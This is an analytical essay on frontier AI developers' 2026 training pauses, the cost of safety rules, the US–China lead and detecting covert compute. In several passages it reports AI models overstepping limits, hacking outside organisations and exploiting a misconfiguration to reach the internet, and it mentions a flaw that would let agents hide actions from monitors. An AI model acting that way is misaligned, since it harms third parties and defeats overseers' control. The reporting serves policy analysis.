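On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks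 on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI had a second reason for caution after concluding on 7 August that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

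The next pause was shorter but covered more work. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed.

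During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI instead launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

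Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three organisations. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Although there had been no new incident, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

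| Developer | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Between late July and mid-August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | About five weeks at most |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Reported on 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
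| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September | Successor launched on 17 November |
| Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

The five-week figure assumes that OpenAI paused its largest run when it announced the Hugging Face incident. If the September pause also stopped that run, it was idle for up to 49 of the 72 days between 21 July and 1 October. OpenAI's other RL training for release lost about 25 days in the same period.

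### What the pauses cost

Rivals continued to release models during the pauses. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, as 9to5Mac, Reuters and 9to5Google reported. But OpenAI's September pause began only two days before Opus 5.5 launched, so Anthropic must have finished training the model before the pause. Any gain to rivals from that pause would appear in later models.

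By November, OpenAI had not obviously fallen behind after pausing training for a few weeks. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. The comparison was imperfect because Fable's score covered 113 tasks and Astra's covered 122, and OpenAI had an interest in the result. Still, such a score would be hard to explain if the pause had left OpenAI behind the leading developers.

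A pause may delay capabilities by less time than it lasts. When one kind of training stops, researchers can design experiments, analyse old results or train smaller models, and the chips can do other work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. If 100,000 of them stood idle for two weeks, at an assumed $2 per hour each, the loss would be about $67 million. This is more than twice Alexander's allowance for a year of safety tests, but the loss was smaller if OpenAI found other uses for the chips.

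A pause could delay a developer's work for longer than the pause itself. A team that loses two weeks may miss its turn on a shared cluster, and restrictions can persist after training resumes. On 18 August, when the two-week pause was over, OpenAI reported that "a significant number of workloads" involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It gave safety and alignment work priority in that move, so capability research waited longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total.

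The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a delay to customers. An October release would have come two and a half to seven weeks before GPT-6.2. OpenAI already had the finished model and kept developing its successor, so it probably lost sales and some user feedback, but its research was delayed little or not at all. The decision applied only to Astra, and OpenAI did sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol.

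All these pauses were voluntary, so a legal pause might set a developer back more than these did. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose a convenient moment, exempt its most valuable work and resume when it is satisfied with its own safeguards. A regulator might take longer to be satisfied. Amodei's six-week delay also came shortly after Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so the company could easily afford it.

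### Costs that continue after a pause

By the end of August, OpenAI had taken on the permanent expense of monitoring its most capable models during RL training and evaluations that involve tools. Simple detectors inspect every token (a small unit of text) that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the model did and why. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing work being monitored.

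The effect on total compute depends on how much of its work the company monitors. If half of its compute goes to monitored activity, monitoring adds 10 per cent to its total computing costs, which is a delay of two to four weeks by Alexander's conversion. If the company monitored everything, the delay would be four to eight weeks. Both delays are much longer than the three to six days for the laws he considered. Under the same conversion, the delay doesn't keep growing, because a company with a fixed disadvantage in compute stays a fixed time behind where it would have been.

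Anthropic has accepted a different kind of continuing burden. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Keeping AI out of research altogether could delay a developer far more than a simple pause, but Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If the company trained a new model every ten weeks, they would have a slightly worse assistant for a fifth of the time.

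A longer wait would matter more. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, with an exception for safety work. If a developer produced a new model every ten weeks, its researchers would spend most or all of their time with the previous model or an even older one. How much this slowed research would depend on how much better each model was at research, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

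Safety work also occupies employees who would otherwise be building the next model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability teams. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Some of this work has commercial value, because better security also protects a company's models from theft.

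Amodei called the delays "costly" and wrote that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gave no figures that would let readers check this. Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes left with no choice by circumstances.

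### When a safety policy depends on competitors

Some companies' own safety policies reflect the objection that regulation lets non-cooperating competitors get ahead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once promised that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

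The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 says more generally that the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

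Anthropic's policy depends on the size of its lead, so its promise is weakest in a close race, which is also when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution. OpenAI's policy depends on what its rivals do about safety, so it has no grounds to lower its standards when a rival is careful, even if the two are level in the race. If two companies both insisted on being safer than each other, they could not keep lowering their standards below each other's indefinitely.

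The clauses are good evidence that companies worry about losing ground, but poor evidence of how much they would lose under a rule, because developers benefit commercially from looser promises whether or not rivals threaten them. Developers also acted more cautiously in 2026 than the clauses required. OpenAI paused training twice while competitors were releasing models, and Anthropic delayed its next model nine months after giving itself more freedom not to.

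Amodei doesn't think such restraint is enough. Diario TI reports that he described Anthropic's new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that he wants binding rules because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He therefore accepts part of the objection, that a developer acting alone can't make the others safe, but uses it to argue for regulation. A law that bound every American developer would remove a company's fear of losing ground to domestic competitors, but not to foreign ones, and Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

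### The cost of going without safeguards

The pauses of August and September were responses to incidents, so one can also attribute them to too few precautions. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and evaluation in which its models used tools. The models that escaped also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applied to its public products at the time. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded in *Path to Astra* that they would have prevented the attack.

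KTVU lists several similar failures at other developers that became public in 2026. Anthropic found its three breaches after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company because a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, partly by guessing passwords and finding others in a public repository. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

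If a rule prevents some of these incidents, its net delay is smaller than its direct delay. Let d be the time a developer spends on complying, P the length of the pause that follows an incident, and p and q the chances of an incident without the rule and with it. The net delay is then:

D = d − (p − q)P

Suppose an incident delays a developer by 25 days, as OpenAI's two pauses together did, and a rule reduces the chance of one from 80 to 20 per cent. The rule saves 15 days on average, so if complying takes ten days, the developer ends up five days ahead. These probabilities are invented, but if Alexander is right that current laws delay developers by only a few days, the laws would need to prevent very little delay to make up for it.

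Alexander argues more broadly that governments tend to overreact after a catastrophe, so even a small disaster involving AI could lead to much harsher rules, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation. He thinks a 1 per cent increase in training costs would probably be worthwhile if it halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe. The argument applies to any country whose government would react this way. But a covert project might carry on after an accident, and then only the open developer would lose time.

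Current laws probably would not prevent many incidents. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it largely relies on frameworks that developers write themselves. Stronger safeguards may not be enough either. OpenAI spent much of August securing its research systems, but a model still reached the internet in September. On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

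## Whether a slower United States would lose its lead to China

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, while most estimates put the United States several months ahead of China. Opponents of slowing down still think this lead is too small to risk, and this is now the most common form of the objection to safety regulation. Chinese AI companies work openly, so H, the time a rival loses by hiding, is close to zero. The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the lead and how much Chinese developers depend on American ones.

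### Who makes the argument

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He also called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Sacks warned that the United States could "hobble" itself with excessive regulation, and noted that about half the world's AI researchers come from China. Senator Ted Cruz has argued since 2025 that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style rules would hinder that.

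Sacks's figures are a stronger argument against some rules than others. If Scott Alexander is right that current laws delay developers by three to six days, that delay is at most about 3 per cent of a six-month lead. A long pause or a tight limit on compute could use up the whole lead.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants American companies to slow down but accepts part of the objection. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies then agree to limit the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He writes that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves (quoted in a reply by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI). If democracies slow down by more than the lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

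Amodei says that the delay (D) must stay shorter than the lead (L). This limit may be too strict, because it leaves out F, the time Chinese developers lose when they have less to copy. But he also writes that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Two years is far longer than any current estimate of the lead, so a delay that long would probably need China's agreement.

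### How large the lead is

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can measure the American lead by how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Using this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a slightly smaller gap on cyber tasks. It estimated that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

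Some estimates of the American lead fell sharply in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, and Sacks said it showed that the United States couldn't risk slowing down with excessive regulation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the gap at a few weeks. However, Chris McGuire said at the CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, that a joint assessment by the American and British governments put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. A high place on one leaderboard is poor evidence of general capability, so the estimate of a few weeks is probably too low.

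The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November, cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. The article suggests the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and the outputs of American models.

All of these figures measure what scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. Whether China would finish first depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to reach a level that the United States reaches first. The forward-looking gap is more uncertain because it is a forecast. Even the backward-looking gap is hard to measure at any given time because developers release models at intervals. If Chinese companies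 released nothing for four months, the measured gap would grow by four months, even if they had made good progress.

Release dates can also understate the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to the lead for this reason, though that figure is the writer's personal estimate. A comparison of public releases would also miss GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

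### How far behind China would be on its own

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much of China's progress comes from distillation. ChinaTalk describes the steps:

1. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
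3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.
4. The remaining lead is therefore about 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch AI measured.

The 13-month lead depends on how a compute advantage is converted into time. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months if all are worth the same. Alexander's conversion, in which ten times the compute is worth one to two years, would give a lead of 14 to 29 months instead.

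The estimate for distillation is weaker still. ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind it "scarce" and mentions DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model as an example. In an experiment of this kind, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This is good evidence that distillation works, but it can't show how many months a large Chinese model gains from Anthropic's Claude, because the model being trained was small, the examples came from DeepSeek's own model and the test covered only mathematics.

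The close match with Epoch AI's measurement may be a coincidence. If the true lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk thinks, and China would be 13 months behind without copying, then copying shortens the lead by only four months.

The compute ratio is also uncertain. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) puts total American compute at nine times China's, but a single leading American laboratory's compute at only about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed a ratio of five to one when explaining why it expected China to be only three to six months behind.

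These ratios may count different chips at different dates, but the choice between them greatly affects the estimated lead. By IFP's conversion, a ratio of 3.5 gives a lead of just under six months. Compute alone would then explain most of the measured gap, leaving little for distillation to explain. A comparison between companies may well be better, because individual companies train the models.

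Saif Khan, who runs the Centre for Technology and Statecraft in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* describes his centre as affiliated with IFP, so we shouldn't count his estimate as independent support for IFP's.

### What Chinese developers copy and what they invent

Distillation is only one way to benefit from following a leader. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where riding close behind someone reduces wind resistance. A company a few months behind can buy the same training data for less, use methods that a leader has already proved, hear about new ideas from researchers, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American work.

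Some of these methods need very little access to the leader. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps a follower. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that copying explains most of China's progress. The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and the paper argues that such a steady lag is more consistent with repeated distillation than with independent invention. But the lag could also stay the same without copying if compute grew at the same rate in both countries, so it is weak evidence either way.

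Others give Chinese developers more credit. Brookings, an American think tank, writes that distillation can improve models only so much and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. According to Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS found that some of DeepSeek's improvements were "genuinely new", and thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two even with extremely aggressive export controls. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) also thinks people exaggerate the contribution of distillation, although he wants sanctions on companies that extract outputs through large-scale fraud.

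According to the newsletter Interconnected, large Chinese technology companies need distillation less than start-ups do because they have plenty of their own data, while start-ups are short of it. Interconnected also says that Anthropic hadn't caught the large companies distilling its models, but that is out of date. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic traced a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in September. Alibaba may still need distillation less than a start-up does, but it evidently considered the campaign worthwhile.

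ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese companies have made important efficiency gains but doubts that these make up for a shortage of chips. American companies can use published Chinese methods too, and they have the compute to run more experiments. This is a good reason to expect the United States to stay ahead on average, but it doesn't rule out a single breakthrough that a Chinese company keeps secret.

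A follower also needs original work to overtake the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought distillation could help the company keep closing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. If an American slowdown left other Chinese companies with less to copy, they might make the same choice. They would lose time at first but depend less on the United States as the slowdown continued.

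The crackdown on distillation could help show how much distillation matters. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right, an effective cut-off should eventually widen the gap from about six months to about 13. If the gap grows to only nine months, distillation was probably worth much less than IFP thought. However, Chinese companies are losing access to rented chips at the same time, so it will be hard to separate the two effects. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and companies may find ways around them.

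### How much delay the lead allows

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would be if the United States slowed down, not only the current one.

Let X be the most time that Chinese developers could lose by having nothing new to copy. Suppose they lose a month for every month the United States loses, until they have lost X. After that they rely on their own work and lose no more time. They then finish first only if:

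D > L + X

The right-hand side is how far behind China would be without copying. With a lead of seven months and 6.5 months saved by copying, the United States could lose 13.5 months before China finished first, nearly twice the limit that Amodei's argument gives. The limit is 15.5 months if the lead is nine months and copying still saves China 6.5, and five months if the lead is four months and copying saves one.

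The assumption that each month of American delay also delays China by a full month is generous to the case for slowing down. Chinese developers would still have older American models to learn from, and could use the extra time to copy them more thoroughly. If each month of American delay set China back only a quarter of a month, a seven-month American lead would be gone after nine and a third months, as in the earlier example.

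ChinaTalk expects that if the United States limited what companies can use to develop AI, such as compute or AI systems that automate research, it would lose a good part of its lead but not all of it, because capability rises much more slowly than compute. By IFP's conversion of compute into time, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would fall back by only about three months.

The table uses the same conversion to show how many months ahead the United States would be at each compute ratio if China copied nothing.

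| American compute compared with China's | No restriction | US gives up half | US gives up three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13.0 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| 9 times | 10.3 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 times | 7.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 5.9 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

Copying would shrink these leads, but it couldn't put China ahead by itself. The United States therefore keeps its lead in every case except the last, where it starts with only 3.5 times China's compute and gives up three quarters of its own. If Chinese developers copy very little, the measured gap of about seven months is almost their whole disadvantage, and the closest row is the one for five times the compute. ChinaTalk's conclusion would then hold for moderate limits, but only narrowly for severe ones.

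The effect of a limit on American compute also depends on its form. These leads stay the same only if American and Chinese compute grow at the same rate. A fixed ceiling on American compute would take away more of the lead each year as China's supply grew, and would eventually have the same effect as a halt.

Parrack proposes a limit that would avoid this problem. The United States could use twice as much compute for research as China does, and the rest for safety, security and serving customers. It would then increase its lead while running its own research below full speed. He also points out that compute has uses other than research. With China's compute as one unit and America's as nine, if both put half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China. However, to keep its research compute at twice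 China's, the American government would need to know how much China was using for research.

The other policy in ChinaTalk's analysis lets companies keep building at full speed but makes them hold new models back longer for testing. The rule slows development only through lost revenue and user feedback, so D is close to zero. Chinese developers, however, have to wait longer to distil new models, so the true lead grows if copying matters and otherwise stays roughly the same.

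Public measurements could give the opposite impression. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would run out of new material, but before then a seven-month gap between released models might appear to shrink to about one month. Politicians might then abandon the rule just as it was beginning to help.

The main harm to the United States would be commercial. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that it would all go to Chinese rivals. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. But customers can switch quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of use in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the most-used models in 2026, according to La Nouvelle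 Tribune.

Delaying release also doesn't slow progress on the models that companies use internally. It might suit someone who worries mainly about public misuse or about losing to China, but it would do much less to address Amodei's concern about how fast AI is improving its successors.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. If so, a seven-month lead now means a larger gap in capability than it used to, and rules that hold back automated research could set the United States back much further than the compute table suggests.

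Suppose a rule keeps American research at its present pace while automation lets Chinese developers work twice as fast. China would gain a month on the United States every month, so a seven-month American lead would last seven months. If automation made Chinese developers only a quarter faster, the lead would last 28 months. ChinaTalk's expectation that the United States would keep its lead therefore doesn't hold for a long ban on automated research, unless automation helps Chinese developers very little.

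Automating AI research might help Chinese companies less than American ones, because AI systems that do research need chips to run and to test their ideas, and Chinese companies have fewer chips. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A limit that reduced the compute American companies spent on research, but left them free to automate it, could preserve some of this advantage.

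On the other hand, the United States may have its smallest lead in the area that matters most, agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. According to ChinaTalk, this is where Chinese companies have copied the most and are closest to the United States. Companies find this ability harder to protect from distillation because customers can see a model's actions in a coding task even when its reasoning is hidden. Most AI research is software work, so China could automate a good deal of it before catching up in general capability.

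Holding models back from the public looks better when progress compounds, because American developers can keep using their newest models for research while their rivals can't distil them. But a stolen model would remove much of this advantage. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight by stealing models or research secrets, and he doesn't think the companies are on track to stop a determined state. He argues that a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. A policy that shortened the lead by two months could therefore make the United States less likely to be overtaken than one that preserved a longer lead but left models and research secrets easy to steal.

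### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Many people who want stronger export controls or measures against distillation argue that a larger lead would make it safe to slow down. Anthropic has suggested that the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. By the simple rule D > L, that lead would allow a pause of at least a year.

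Qian doubts that a larger lead would change many minds. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian thinks the fear of China is mostly psychological, because people keep describing China as catching up even when tests consistently show it behind. They also point to Chinese strengths that don't translate into frontier models.

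Qian concludes that China's advantages in electricity and talent are unlikely to matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but can't turn the extra power into compute without advanced chips. It also trains many excellent researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments.

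She is probably right that "get ahead first" has no natural end. But we can still use the inequality to estimate the right lead for each rule, whatever China's electricity supply. An opponent who rejects a three-month delay despite a seven-month lead should explain which estimate is wrong, or why some other advantage matters more.

Companies also have an interest in describing AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen argued in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is a Chinese victory. Supporters of pacing have commercial interests too. Anthropic, for example, would benefit from a ban on distilling its models. These interests are a reason to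 check the figures, but they don't make the figures wrong.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that countries can't gain lasting security by removing safety rules, because AI capabilities spread so fast that the resulting advantage may last only months. Sacks argues that such a short lead makes every month count, but racing may do little to increase the lead if China's progress depends on American progress. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who speeds up with the boat but never overtakes it. Abiri's argument is weaker if the advantage compounds, because a lead of even a few months might then become permanent.

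In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and would leave less chance for safety research to work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits of winning at much lower risk. If they are right, the United States might sensibly accept a safety rule even if the rule let China finish first. Whether accepting it would be sensible depends on how bad a rival's success would be, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

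Their alternative needs a willing partner, and neither government welcomed Amodei's proposal. Alberto of *The Algorithmic Bridge* writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese reaction was to call it a "Cold War playbook". But Beijing can reject an American plan to slow down and still support safety rules. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy researcher Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem.

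China also regulates its AI companies, and since 2023 it has required providers of many public generative AI services to register their algorithms and complete security assessments. These duties probably delay releases more than research, so they may not slow China's most advanced work by much. Any delay they do cause reduces the advantage China would gain from an American rule. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could also change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases. If China stopped publishing its best models, developers elsewhere would have less to build on, and other governments would find it harder to measure how far behind China was.

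## Hiding the computing power

China's AI companies work in the open, so they lose almost no time to secrecy. A covert project has to hide its computers as well as its purpose. Hiding them may slow the project down, which raises H in the inequality. The concealment may also fail, which gives other governments a chance to stop the project. The delay and the risk of discovery both depend on how much computing power the project needs.

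### The footprint of one training run

Suppose a covert project wants to finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Its chips can perform at most 10^15 operations per second and reach 40 per cent of that speed in practice.

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the project must perform about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second.
2. Each chip manages 4 × 10^14 per second in practice, so the project needs about 145,000 chips.
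3. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the project needs about 217 megawatts.

These inputs are reasonable but not exact. The run is five times California's threshold. Frontier training runs in 2025 used roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, according to figures in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), so a somewhat larger run is plausible for a leading model a year later. The chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H100. The project would need 193,000 chips if they ran at 30 per cent of their full speed, or 116,000 at 50 per cent.

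The power figure is probably a little high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and *How to Catch a GPU* gives about 1 megawatt for 1,000. At those rates the project would need 145 to 174 megawatts.

Epoch AI put Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, more than four times the power in the example. The number of chips in the example is close to what a leading company uses, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips.

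A project could make itself less conspicuous by accepting a slower run. A year-long run would need about 40,000 chips and 60 megawatts, but it would finish almost nine months later. That delay is longer than the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones on Epoch AI's index. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about eight years. H can therefore be very large for a project that has to stay small, unless it finds a way to use less computing power.

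### Who could notice it

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting violations into three classes by whose cooperation they need. The first, national technical means, here includes energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers as well as satellite images. The second is inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, all of which require access. The third needs the cooperation of chip makers, who would build chips that reveal their location or automatically report forbidden uses.

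The different parts of the footprint are visible to different people.

| Part of the footprint | Who could notice it | Why the evidence may be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Manufacturers, and any inspectors the country admits | Only specialists can recognise a violation |
| Sales and shipments | Sellers, customs officers and banks | The same chips have many lawful uses |
| Power supply | The electricity company and its government | Many other customers use a lot of power |
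| Heat and construction | Anyone with suitable satellite images | Builders can conceal or disguise a site |

Chip production is the hardest of these to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chips. The latest chips require lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a factory's floor area and the number of these machines it has to estimate the most it could produce.

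The example run would also take a noticeable share of the world's chip supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The project's 145,000 chips would be 7 to 10 per cent of that and would cost about $4.3 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. A manufacturer, customs service or bank looking for such a purchase would have a good chance of finding it. A purchase of 5,000 chips would be only about 0.3 per cent of the year's supply.

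Power is a weaker clue because many other buildings use a lot of it. An electricity company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. This is probably an undercount, since the data leave out some company-owned and Chinese facilities. A load of 217 megawatts is much rarer, though it doesn't prove that the building contains AI chips. Another government would also need the electricity company's help or espionage to get the figures.

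Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and deliveries, and infrared images can show heat. Both work well with power data, because a disguised building may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Power data are especially useful for finding underground sites, which satellite images are likely to miss.

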